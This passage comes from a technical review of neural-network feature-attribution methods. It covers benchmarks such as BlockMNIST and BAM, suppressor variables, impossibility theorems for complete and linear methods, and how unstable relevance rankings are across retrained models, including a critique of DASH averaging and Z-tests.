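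A linear model reproduces the effect. Let x1 and x2 stand for the two positions, with a value of 1 for the digit 1, −1 for the digit 0, and 0 for the pattern. The model f = x1 + x2 classifies every image correctly. For the image (1, 0), its gradient is (1, 1), though the second position contains no digit. The gradient correctly describes how the output would change if a digit appeared there, but it doesn't identify which part of this image produced the output. Gradient times input gives the better answer of (1, 0), but only because this example codes the pattern as 0, whereas the pattern in the real images has bright pixels.

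Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simplified dataset and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. They showed that one of the classifiers with the widest possible margin between the classes has a gradient that is equally large in every block where the signal can occur and zero in all other blocks.

Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LRP, guided backpropagation and occlusion also highlighted the pattern. The occlusion result raises a problem for the benchmark, because occlusion measures how much the output changes when part of the input is covered. If covering the pattern changed the logit, the logit depended on the pattern, even though the predicted class stayed the same. The known answer in BlockMNIST is about the class, so a score for the logit can disagree with it without being wrong.

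The leak also depends on how the network was trained. Shah and colleagues made some networks more robust by training them on images with small changes designed to mislead the network. For these networks, every method highlighted only the digit, except LRP on the convolutional network.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, took a different approach and trained two models to rely on different parts of the same photographs. Their dataset, BAM, consists of 100,000 images made by pasting one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog, into one of ten kinds of scene, such as a bedroom. One network learned to name the object and the other to name the scene. To confirm that the networks used different parts, Yang and Kim removed the objects or the scenes:

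| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10 percent accuracy. Yang and Kim claimed only that a dog should score higher in the object network than in the scene network, not that they knew the exact score any pixel should get. Among the methods that score parts of an image, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both, which supports the result of Adebayo and colleagues. The objection about a single digit on a black background doesn't apply here, because these images contain more than one thing to look at.

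In a finer version of the comparison, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks and varied how many kinds of scene had a dog in them. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, the network used the dog to recognize those scenes, and removing it lowered accuracy on them from 97 to 78 percent. When dogs appeared in every scene, removing the dog lowered accuracy by only 2 points. The Grad-CAM scores for the dog closely followed this decline in importance, while the other maps changed much less.

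Another of their tests used only one network. They adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely affected any logit, then checked whether the region's average score changed by more than 10 percent. For most methods, the score rose in over 80 percent of images. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, although the plain gradient had done poorly in the comparison between networks.

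| Method | Randomised weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | Uninformative block (Shah and colleagues) | Dog with almost no effect (Yang and Kim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Highlighted | Among the two best |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Not tested | Among the two best |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Highlighted | Dog highlighted |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays the same | Highlighted | Dog highlighted |

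These results come from image networks of 2018 to 2021, and some carry over to newer models better than others. Multiplying by the input makes maps resemble the input in any network, including a language model. A network that has to detect a clue that could appear in several places can be sensitive to all of them, whether the clue is a digit or a word. The ranking of the methods is less certain to hold, because it changes between tests even on the same dataset.

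### Synthetic data and suppressor variables

With tables of numbers, researchers can write the rule that produces the labels. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*. They generated datasets of 1,000 records in which two to six features determined the label and up to about 2,000 others were noise. In one dataset, a record was positive if its first two features, plotted as a point, fell on a ring. In another, it was positive if exactly one of the two features was above one half, a continuous version of the two-coin example in the first section. The researchers trained a small neural network on each dataset and counted how many of the informative features each method ranked at the top.

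On the ring, ten methods applied to the network found 24 to 27 percent of the informative features, averaged over datasets of different widths. A random ranking would average about 18 percent, partly because any ranking scores 100 percent when the dataset has only two features. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees with its own importance score, found all of the informative features. On the second dataset, the ten methods found 52 to 55 percent, and the random forest found about the same.

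The network had barely learned the ring once there were more than 32 features, and its predictions were close to chance, so the results don't show that all ten methods failed. If a network bases its output on noise, a faithful score should rank noise highest. Passemiers and colleagues make this point themselves. The methods' nearly identical results also suggest that the problem was the network, since methods as different as the plain gradient and Shapley values would be unlikely to fail in the same way. The rule behind the data shows which features a model should rely on only if the model has learned that rule. Yang and Kim removed parts of the images to test whether their models had learned the rule, as did Shah and colleagues.

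A fifth dataset had seven features that caused the label and 74 that were only correlated with it. No method distinguished the two groups well. The ten methods placed 14 to 19 percent of the causes in their top seven features, and SHAP on the random forest placed 29 percent.

A benchmark also has to define which features count as relevant, and suppressor variables make this difficult. A suppressor carries no information about the label on its own but helps a model correct another feature. Suppose the label z is 1 or −1, and a sensor records z plus some electrical interference n, which is also 1 or −1 and independent of z. A second sensor records only the interference:

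x1 = z + n, x2 = n.

All four combinations of z and n are equally likely. x2 alone does not help predict z. x1 alone determines z when it equals 2 or −2, which happens half the time. Otherwise z has to be guessed, so the best accuracy using only x1 is 75 percent. A model with logit 3·x1 − 3·x2, which equals 3·z, is always right.

For a record with z = 1 and n = −1, x1 = 0, x2 = −1 and the logit is 3. Gradient times input, integrated gradients from (0, 0) and marginal Shapley values all give (0, 3), so x2 gets all the credit even though it is unrelated to the label. Conditional Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5), because the expected logit stays at 0 when only one feature is known and rises to 3 when both are known.

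All of these scores correctly describe the model, since replacing x2 with 0 lowers the logit from 3 to 0. A benchmark that counts only features associated with the label as relevant would still mark them as errors. It would be wrong, however, to conclude from the scores that interference predicts the label.

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives a medical example with the same structure. Suppose people chew gum because they smoke or because they have an earache, and a researcher without data on smoking predicts cancer from gum chewing and earaches. A gum chewer without an earache is more likely to be a smoker, so knowing about earaches helps the model predict cancer from gum chewing. Someone who reads the model's relevance scores as facts about the disease might conclude that earaches are related to cancer.

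### Limits on complete and linear methods

Benchmarks test particular networks, but some mathematical results apply to whole classes of methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

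The theorem is about using relevance scores to predict how a model's output would respond to a small change in one feature, such as whether slightly raising a loan applicant's income would raise or lower the output. Suppose a rule makes this prediction from the relevance scores alone. Let p be its lowest success rate on any model whose output would rise, and q its lowest success rate on any model whose output would fall. Then p + q can't be more than 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

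The theorem assumes that some of the reference inputs lie outside the small range of values that the question is about, and that the class of models includes functions made of many straight pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

A model with a single feature is enough to show how the proof works. Completeness alone then fixes the score, which must be f(x) − f(x′). With x = 2 and x′ = 0, we get:

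| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3·x | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 6·ReLU(x) − 12·ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| 6·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(1 − x) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The first three models get the same score, but near x = 2 one rises, one falls and one is flat. The fourth gets a score of 0 even though it rises as steeply as the first. The general proof uses the same idea. It keeps the function fixed near x and changes it further away, where the reference inputs are, to give the score any chosen value. If the model is a sum of separate functions, linearity allows this for each feature separately.

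People do make the inference that the theorem rules out. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks may rarely bend in the ways it relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that the methods can fail on average as well. They recommend the much simpler approach of changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the output. Running the second model in the table at 1.9 and 2.1 is enough to show that its output is falling there. The plain gradient also gives the right answer if the change is small enough. The theorem does not count against using integrated gradients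 or SHAP to divide the difference between two outputs among the features, which is what completeness was designed for.

### Boolean counterexamples to Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticise Shapley values using functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee.

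A switch with three binary inputs illustrates the problem. It outputs x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. We assume all eight input combinations are equally likely, so marginal and conditional removal give the same result.

- At (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Knowing x1 and x2 guarantees this, and so does knowing x2 and x3, so all three features are relevant. The Shapley values are 0 for x1, 3/8 for x2 and 1/8 for x3.
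- At (1, 1, 0), the output is again 1, but only x1 and x2 together guarantee it. x3 is irrelevant, because the switch never reads it when x1 = 1. Its Shapley value is −1/8.

So a relevant feature can get a score of 0, and an irrelevant one can get a nonzero score. At (1, 1, 1), x1 scores 0 because its effects cancel. Learning x1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if only x2 is known, lowers it by 1/4 if only x3 is known, and otherwise has no effect. Huang and Marques-Silva show that an irrelevant feature can even outrank a relevant one for the same prediction.

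Whether this makes Shapley values inadequate depends on what the reader wants from them. They average over situations in which x1 is still unknown, and in those situations x3 = 0 lowers the expected output. But many people take a nonzero score to mean that the feature mattered for this prediction, and the switch example shows that this reading is unsafe. Someone who needs to know which features guarantee an output can search for the minimal sets directly, which is easy for a small Boolean function but can take far too long for a large network.

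### Local, global and data-level importance

Harel and colleagues asked whether one scoring system could be consistent across single inputs, whole datasets, models and the data themselves, and proved two negative results.

In the first, the global score of a feature has to equal the average of its local scores, and likewise for the value v(S) of each set of features. Harel and colleagues combine this with a score called MCI, which gives each feature the largest improvement it makes to any set of other features. MCI is attractive for studying data because two duplicate features both get full credit. Suppose there are two records with these values:

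| Known features | Record 1 | Record 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The MCI scores are (1, 2) for the first record and (1, 1) for the second, which average to (1, 1.5). The scores computed from the last column are (0.5, 1). (The published example contains arithmetic errors, but they don't change the conclusion.) The two results differ because the largest improvement can come from a different set of features in each record. Shapley values avoid this conflict because they satisfy the additivity axiom, so they are an option for anyone who wants local scores to average to a global one, but duplicate features will then split the credit between them.

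The second result is about two copies of one feature, as in the thermometer example. Harel and colleagues require that a feature the model ignores scores 0, and that a model that predicts every label perfectly has the same scores as the data. If one perfect model reads only x1 and another reads only x2, then the data score of x2 must be 0 because the first model ignores it, and the data score of x1 must be 0 because the second model ignores it. Neither feature then has any importance in the data, although either one determines the label completely.

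The conflict with SHAP that Harel and colleagues describe applies only to the marginal version. Conditional Shapley values satisfy the first requirement but violate the second, because they split the credit equally between the copies in both models. Marginal Shapley values do the reverse, so even a perfect model's scores don't show how important a feature is in the data.

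## How much do relevance scores change when a model is retrained?

Harel and colleagues' two perfect models rely on different copies of the same feature. Someone who trains a network usually sees only one of the models that the same code could have produced. To find out how much relevance scores differ between these models, researchers train the network many times and score each version.

### Inputs, approximation and training

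Two analyses of the same model can produce different global rankings because they averaged the scores over different inputs. For example, if f = x1 + x2 and the two features are independent with the same distribution, whichever feature happens to take larger values in the sample will rank first. The rankings can also differ because the scores are estimated by random sampling, as in KernelSHAP. A study of retraining has to rule out both causes before it can attribute a difference to the training run.

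In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured the approximation error on a dataset that describes 569 breast tumours with 30 features, giving 435 pairs of features. They called a pair unstable if its two features switched order in more than 10 percent of comparisons. They first trained one neural network and ran KernelSHAP on it 20 times, each time taking the replacement values from a new random set of records. Then they trained 20 networks from different starting weights.

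| What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP's random draws, 50 records | 11% |
| KernelSHAP's random draws, 200 records | 4% |
| The trained network | 87% |

Sampling noise was therefore a small part of the problem here, and more computation would have reduced it further. But no amount of computation on one model reduces the variation between models. In simulated data with correlated features, rankings from single models flipped 16 to 19 percent of the time, and recomputing each model's SHAP values on resampled data did not change that rate.

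The effect of the input sample is harder to isolate. Caraker and colleagues also trained 50 models on the tumour data with XGBoost, the decision-tree program. When each model had its own random split into training and test records, 37 percent of the pairs were unstable, compared with 23 percent when all the models shared one split. They attribute the difference to the test records, but a new split changes the training records too, so the difference could come from either or both.

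### Starting weights, data order and dropout

A seed usually fixes several random choices at once. To separate three of them, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained networks in pools of 100. The networks in one pool differed only in their starting weights, in another only in the order of the training data, in a third only in their dropout choices, and in a fourth in all three. Dropout switches off a random half of the units it applies to at each training step. They trained all four pools for each combination of five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of examples per training step), for a total of 8,000 networks.

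Apicella and colleagues used a small fully connected network for the three tabular datasets, which cover recordings of spoken letters (617 features), handwritten digits (64) and artificial waveforms (21). They used a convolutional network for the other two datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), which contain small images.

Within each pool, they kept the networks whose test accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best one, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. This gives a small, practical version of the Rashomon set. They then took every pair of these networks and every test input that both assigned to the same class, and compared the two sets of relevance scores:

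top-k overlap = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k,

with k between 5 and 25 percent of the features. They computed the scores with the plain gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP. None of these methods involves random sampling, and all the networks in a comparison saw the same test inputs, so the differences come from training.

On the tabular data, the important features generally overlapped least between networks with different starting weights. They overlapped more between networks that differed only in data order or dropout. When all three varied, as in ordinary training, the overlap was about as low as when only the starting weights varied. The pattern was much the same for all four scoring methods.

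Different starting weights produced smaller Rashomon sets than dropout did, but the networks in those sets disagreed more, both in their relevance scores and in their predictions. The sets were smaller because accuracy varied more (a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points on the spoken letters with the smallest batches, against 0.9 for dropout), which left fewer networks close to the best. Apicella and colleagues measured disagreement in predictions as the share of test inputs on which at least two networks in the set disagree. Adding networks to a set can't lower that share, so the greater disagreement in the smaller sets can't be explained by their size.

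For the image networks, the source of randomness made less difference, and the overlap hardly changed with the tolerance. Apicella and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to the kind of data, the number of features or the type of network, because all three changed together. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also 100 times higher for the image networks. Apicella and colleagues suggest that lists are more likely to agree by chance when they contain about 307 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values than when they contain a handful of features. But if two lists each contain a random tenth of the features, they share a tenth of their members on average, however many features there are.

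Apicella and colleagues always used the same seed to hold a source of randomness fixed, so for a given dataset, every network in the data-order and dropout pools started from the same weights. Different starting weights might have produced more or less agreement. The overlap also excludes inputs on which a pair of networks predicted different classes. On CIFAR-10, at least two of the near-best networks disagreed on up to about half of the test images.

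### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Researchers usually build text classifiers by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2023 in French, 2024 in English), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues fine-tuned the French model CamemBERT with different random seeds to separate opinion pieces from news among 10,000 articles by the Belgian broadcaster RTBF.

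Bogaert and colleagues compared only models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and only texts to which those models gave the same label. They found that the words' LRP scores still varied between models, even though the predictions gave no reason to prefer one model over another. They conclude that the explanation of a single model isn't enough, and that researchers should describe how the scores are distributed, for example with a box plot for each word. A logistic regression on hand-built linguistic features was slightly less accurate, but it gave the same scores every time because its training always converges on the same solution. Adding features suggested by CamemBERT's explanations recovered some of the accuracy and kept the scores repeatable. Scores that are repeatable on one dataset can still change if the training data change.

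Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, applied the same approach at a larger scale, fine-tuning 200 models for each dataset. The seed controlled the data order, dropout and the starting weights of the final classification layer. The rest of the network always started from the same pretrained weights, so the results exclude any variation that repeating the pretraining would add.

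Stability here is the average correlation between each model's LRP scores for a text and the mean scores of the other models. It is 1 when all models give the words the same pattern of relevance and about 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

Loncour and colleagues' first dataset had 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes that differed in one word, which was "John" in one class and "James" in the other. From the 200 models, they selected 100 equivalent ones, all with perfect test accuracy, and explained their predictions for 80 texts. Stability was close to 1, and nearly all the relevance went to the name. When they shuffled the words of every sentence and trained again, stability fell slightly, and the fall was statistically significant for all but one text.

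In a second version, a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. LRP can score only words that are present, so it could not score this absence. Stability for this class fell to around 0.7, although the models still classified perfectly. Even this figure overstates the reliability of the explanations, because part of the agreement seems to reflect position in the sentence rather than evidence for the class. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word got more relevance on average.

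The measure also gives higher numbers than a direct comparison of two models would. Suppose each model's scores consist of a common pattern plus independent noise of equal size. If the scores of two models correlate at r, the scores of one model correlate with the average of many at about √r, because averaging removes most of the noise. A value of 0.7 would therefore mean a correlation of about 0.49 between two models.

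Finally, Loncour and colleagues compared two real tasks. The models distinguished astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts with 99.8 percent accuracy, and classified French articles as news or opinion with about 96 percent accuracy. The choice of task affected stability more than word order or class did. The researchers suspect that the abstracts' distinctive vocabulary explains the difference in stability, but the two tasks also differ in language, text length and the pretrained model.

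### New training data

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured how much global rankings depend on which records are in the training set. They randomly split each dataset into training and test records 100 times, trained a model on each training set, and compared the resulting rankings. Their supervised experiments covered 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, all tabular. The scores included linear coefficients, the built-in importance scores of decision trees, permutation importance, Shapley values, and gradient and propagation methods for neural networks.

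Their main measure, average overlap, is the mean of the top-1, top-2, and so on up to top-k overlaps, so it gives more weight to the top of the list than top-k overlap does. If two models rank three features as (a, b, c) and (b, a, c), the overlaps are 0, 1 and 1, so the average overlap is 2/3, although the top-3 overlap is 1.

Feature rankings generally had low stability, lower than that of the predictions, and were less stable for classification than for regression. On a genetic dataset called DNase, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method was below 0.3. No method was the most stable on all datasets. High stability isn't evidence that a ranking is right, because a program that always listed the features alphabetically would score a perfect 1.

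Gan and colleagues also tested the common belief that more accurate models have more reliable explanations. When they compared methods within each dataset, accuracy and stability were significantly related in only two datasets. In one of those, neural networks had failed almost completely at both prediction and stability, which was enough to produce the correlation. They also found no significant relationship when they compared each method's results across datasets.

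### Why correlated features make scores unstable

Models A and B show that accuracy doesn't determine the relevance scores. Suppose we train a model with logit w1·x1 + w2·x2 by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to lower the loss. The two thermometers agree in every record, so each step changes w1 and w2 by the same amount. Training can therefore change the sum of the weights until it reaches 3, but the difference w1 − w2 stays at its starting value.

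| Starting weights | Final weights | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5), model B | tie |
| (2, −1) | (3, 0), model A | x1 |
| (−1, 2) | (0, 3), A with the features swapped | x2 |
| (0.1, 0) | (1.55, 1.45) | x1 |
| (0, 0.1) | (1.45, 1.55) | x2 |

All five models make the same predictions on the data. In the last two rows, a tiny difference in starting weights reverses the ranking. The order of the data has no effect because every step treats the two weights alike, whichever records it uses. This fits the pattern Apicella and colleagues found in their tabular data, although real networks have many layers and their features are rarely exact copies.

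A penalty on large weights slowly shrinks the difference between w1 and w2, and a higher learning rate speeds this up. The image networks were trained with such a penalty, which may be one reason their starting weights mattered less, but nobody has tested this.

If two features are highly correlated but not identical, one way of dividing the weight between them fits the data better than others, but only slightly. Let x1 and x2 have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The logits of A and B differ by 1.5·(x1 − x2), and the mean squared difference is 4.5·(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.98 this is 0.09, so the two logits typically differ by 0.3, while each has a standard deviation of about 3 across records. Moderate label noise can easily hide this difference.

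High correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues found that the order of "worst perimeter" and "worst area" in the tumour data flipped in 48 percent of comparisons. These features have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but one is clearly more important in the models, and their order flipped in only 2 percent of comparisons.

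### No single ranking matches models that disagree

Caraker and colleagues turn this instability into a theorem. They ask for one ranking of the features with three properties:

- It matches every model. If a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- It stays the same for all models.
- It orders every pair, without ties.

They call these properties faithful, stable and complete. The terms are a little confusing, because "complete" does not mean that the scores add up to the output, and a ranking counts as "faithful" if it agrees with the scores, even if the scores describe the model badly.

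The theorem, which has a short proof, rules out any ranking with all three properties if two of the models put some pair of features in opposite orders.

1. Suppose model f scores j above k, and model g scores k above j.
2. A ranking that orders every pair must put one of the two first. Say it is j.
3. The ranking is the same for all models, so it also puts j first for g.
4. To match g, it would have to put k first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts k first instead, the same argument applies to f.

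Model A and its mirror image, whose logit is 3·x2, are such a pair. Their gradient scores for (x1, x2) are (3, 0) and (0, 3), so any ranking of the two features contradicts one model's scores.

The result follows from the definitions once we assume the disagreement. The proof doesn't use correlation, accuracy or any property of SHAP. It would also work for two critics who disagree about which of two films is better, since no strict ranking of the films can match both. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is deliberately simple and compare it to Arrow's theorem on voting. The comparison is generous, because Arrow derives his contradiction from conditions that don't obviously conflict, while here the conflict is part of the assumption.

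The practical question is when accurate models rank two features in opposite orders. Models A and B don't, since B gives both features the same score. Whether models do this also depends on the scoring method. Conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between the two thermometers in all of these models, so the theorem doesn't apply to these values. Caraker and colleagues extend their result to conditional scores, but their argument requires a model that gives the two features unequal conditional scores, and no such model exists when the features are exact copies.

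Given this proof, one can report a separate ranking for each model, leave some pairs of features unordered, or publish one full ranking and accept that it contradicts some of the models. Another option is to score the two thermometers as a group, which avoids the conflict because the group gets the same score in all of these models.

### Assumptions, bounds and the survey of 77 datasets

The preprint's other claims go well beyond this theorem and need separate support. To show that opposite rankings must occur, Caraker and colleagues assume that two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them changes neither the distribution of the data nor how the training procedure treats them. For any model in which x1 ranks higher, swapping the roles of the two features then gives a model with the same expected loss in which x2 ranks higher. Training is equally likely to produce either model,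 so each ranking occurs half the time if exact ties never occur.

This argument is sound, but real features are seldom interchangeable. The paper's subtitle mentions only collinearity, and one of its theorems is that opposite rankings occur at any correlation above zero, which is too strong. The researchers found no unstable pairs in loan data from Lending Club, where correlations between features were as high as 0.86. They explain that two features must be similar in importance, as well as correlated, for their ranking to be unstable. It is unclear how similar they must be, because at a correlation of 0.9, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48 percent when the two features' effects differ by 0.2, and another gives 0.

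They also derive how unevenly different kinds of model divide the credit between correlated features. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, the predicted ratio between the favoured feature and another in its group is

ratio = 1 / (1 − ρ²).

The formula assumes that every split on a feature contributes equally to its score, and that one feature takes the lead in the first tree and captures all the signal it can. At ρ = 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but in the paper's XGBoost simulations the measured ratio of splits was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for depth 6. A correction fitted to the data works for single-split trees but not for all depths. The paper describes these bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

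According to the paper, the ratio for Lasso, a regression method that favours few features, is infinite at any correlation above zero because Lasso keeps only one feature from each group. This is not true in general. Suppose the label is x1 + x2 plus noise, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. If Lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.15 times the sum of the absolute weights, then with enough data it keeps both features, each with a weight of 0.9. For random forests, whose trees are independent of one another, the predicted ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The paper has no formula for neural networks.

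Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and report 305 theorems and lemmas derived from 16 axioms. This confirms that the results follow from the axioms as written, but not that real training satisfies those axioms. The measured ratios suggest that some of them are rough approximations.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset, ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68 percent), at least one such pair was unstable, meaning that at least 3 of the 20 models ranked its features in the opposite order from the majority.

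A dataset counts toward the 68 percent if it has just one unstable pair, even if both features are near the bottom of the list, so the figure doesn't mean that 68 percent of published rankings are wrong. Datasets with more features have more pairs, which helps explain why the rate was 93 percent for datasets with 20 or more features and 35 percent for the rest. The survey also used only one kind of model.

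The survey describes 68 percent as a conservative lower bound because 20 models will miss some unstable pairs. It puts the chance of detecting one at 32 percent in one place and about 60 percent in another. But some stable pairs can also be counted as unstable. If each model has a 5 percent chance of reversing a pair, that pair has about an 8 percent chance of being counted as unstable, and a dataset may contain dozens of such pairs. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common in tabular data, but it doesn't establish a minimum.

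### Testing one pair of features

For a particular pair, Caraker and colleagues propose a Z-test. Train M models, subtract k's score from j's in each one, and compute

Z = |mean difference| / (s / √M),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If five models give differences of 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, the mean is 1, s is 1.58 and Z is 1.41. They treat a pair as unstable if Z is below 1.96, and recommend at least five models. With so few, the usual statistical threshold would be 2.78.

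The test is useful for finding suspicious pairs. Z and the flip rate had a correlation of −0.89 across the tumour data. Part of this correlation is automatic because both numbers are calculated from the same scores. Random numbers gave a correlation of −0.56.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence of stability than the preprint claims. It states that rankings are stable when Z is at least 1.96, with a flip rate of at most 2.5 percent apart from a correction term. But Z tests whether the average difference is above zero, and with enough models even a tiny average difference passes. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of models that rank two features in the opposite order from the average is Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and M is the number of models. For Z = 1.96, this share is 19 percent with 5 models and 35 percent with 25. Reducing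 it to 2.5 percent would require a Z of about 4.4 with 5 models and 9.8 with 25. It is simpler to report how many models put each feature first.

### Averaging scores over models

To reduce the variation between training runs, Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH, which averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over M models that differ only in their random choices. If a score has standard deviation σ between training runs, the average has standard deviation σ/√M, or σ/5 for 25 models. The average estimates the expected score under a training procedure. If all the models use the same training data, it doesn't account for the variation that Gan and colleagues measured by drawing new training sets.

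The number of models needed depends on how far apart two features are. For at most a 5 percent chance that the averages come out in the wrong order, the formula is

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference between the features' expected scores and σ is now the standard deviation of the difference between runs. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area in the tumour data, Δ is about 0.15·σ, which requires about 120.

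Caraker and colleagues report that the flip rate for this pair fell from 45 percent with one model to 30 percent when averaging 25 models and zero when averaging 50. The zero is misleading because they had only 50 models, so they could form only one set of 50. Their formula predicts a flip rate of about 14 percent for a new set of 50.

If the two features are interchangeable, Δ is 0 and no number of models will settle the order. Suppose half of all training runs produce model A, with scores (6, 0) at (2, 2), and the other half produce its mirror image, with scores (0, 6). The averages approach (3, 3) as more models are added, but they can't be equal with 25 models because 25 is odd. A 13 to 12 split gives (3.12, 2.88), and the next 25 models are just as likely to give the reverse. An analyst who wants to report a tie has to decide in advance how small a difference counts as a tie.

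A related approach leaves a pair unordered if the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. In simulations with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, its flip rate was 0.2 to 3.1 percent, compared with 3.1 to 3.8 percent for averages over 25 models. However, it ordered only about 22 of the 40 pairs, while averaging ordered all of them. The preprint also argues that the mean is the best unbiased way to combine the models' scores. That holds if the scores are normally distributed, but for some distributions with many extreme values the median varies less.

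More seriously, the average may not describe any model that exists. In the example above, every trained model relies on one thermometer and ignores the other, but their average scores are equal. A hospital that uses model A needs to know which thermometer's failure would ruin its predictions, and the average doesn't show this. Apicella and colleagues advise reporting the spread of the scores along with the average, such as the standard deviation across models or how often each feature appears in the top k. Here, the spread would show that each score is either 0 or 6, never the average of 3.

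Caraker and colleagues simulated 25 credit models with five correlated income features. Of 6,602 rejected applicants, 43 percent would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which model the lender used. Averaging scores across the models gives each applicant one stable reason, and the preprint recommends this for denial notices. But the lender used only one model, and the averaged reason may have played no part in that model's decision. For someone debugging a deployed model, the preprint recommends single-model scores with a warning about instability. A rejected applicant has at least as good a claim to an explanation of the model that was actually used.

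A lender could avoid the conflict by basing its decisions on the average of the models' logits. For methods that are additive in the model, such as the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a fixed reference and marginal Shapley values, the average of the models' signed scores equals the score of the averaged model. For example, averaging the logits of A and its mirror image gives 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2, which is model B, and B's scores at (2, 2) are (3, 3), the average of the two models' scores.

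This works only with signed scores, but DASH averages absolute ones. At (2, 2), the earlier model with logit 13·x1 − 10·x2 and its mirror image have marginal Shapley values of (26, −20) and (−20, 26). The signed average is (3, 3), which again describes model B, their combination. The average of the absolute values is (23, 23), which is far too high for the combined model and doesn't match either of the originals.

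## Do similar scores show that two models share a feature?

Published claims that two models share a feature are usually based on similar relevance scores, without the ablation that the definition requires. But two models can have similar scores without sharing the feature, or share it and have quite different scores.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose two programs each pick 10 of 100 features at random. Each feature on the first list has a 10 percent chance of being on the second, so the lists have one feature in common on average. For two lists of k features out of d,

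- expected number in common = k²/d
- expected top-k overlap = k/d.

Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* derives the first formula from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Under this distribution, the lists in this example share no features 33 percent of the time and three or more features 6 percent of the time.

Chance agreement is more likely with more models. A feature appears in at least two of five random lists with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ − 5·0.1·0.9⁴ = 0.081, so about eight of the 100 features would count as "shared" even if the models had nothing in common. Requiring at least three of the five lists lowers the expected number to 0.9.

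When there are few features, even extensive agreement between models is weak evidence that they share one. The heel-pad ultrasound study in the first section counted how many of seven classifiers ranked each of eight features in their top five. The seven lists have 35 places in total, divided among the eight features, so the average count is 4.4 out of 7 regardless of how the classifiers rank them.

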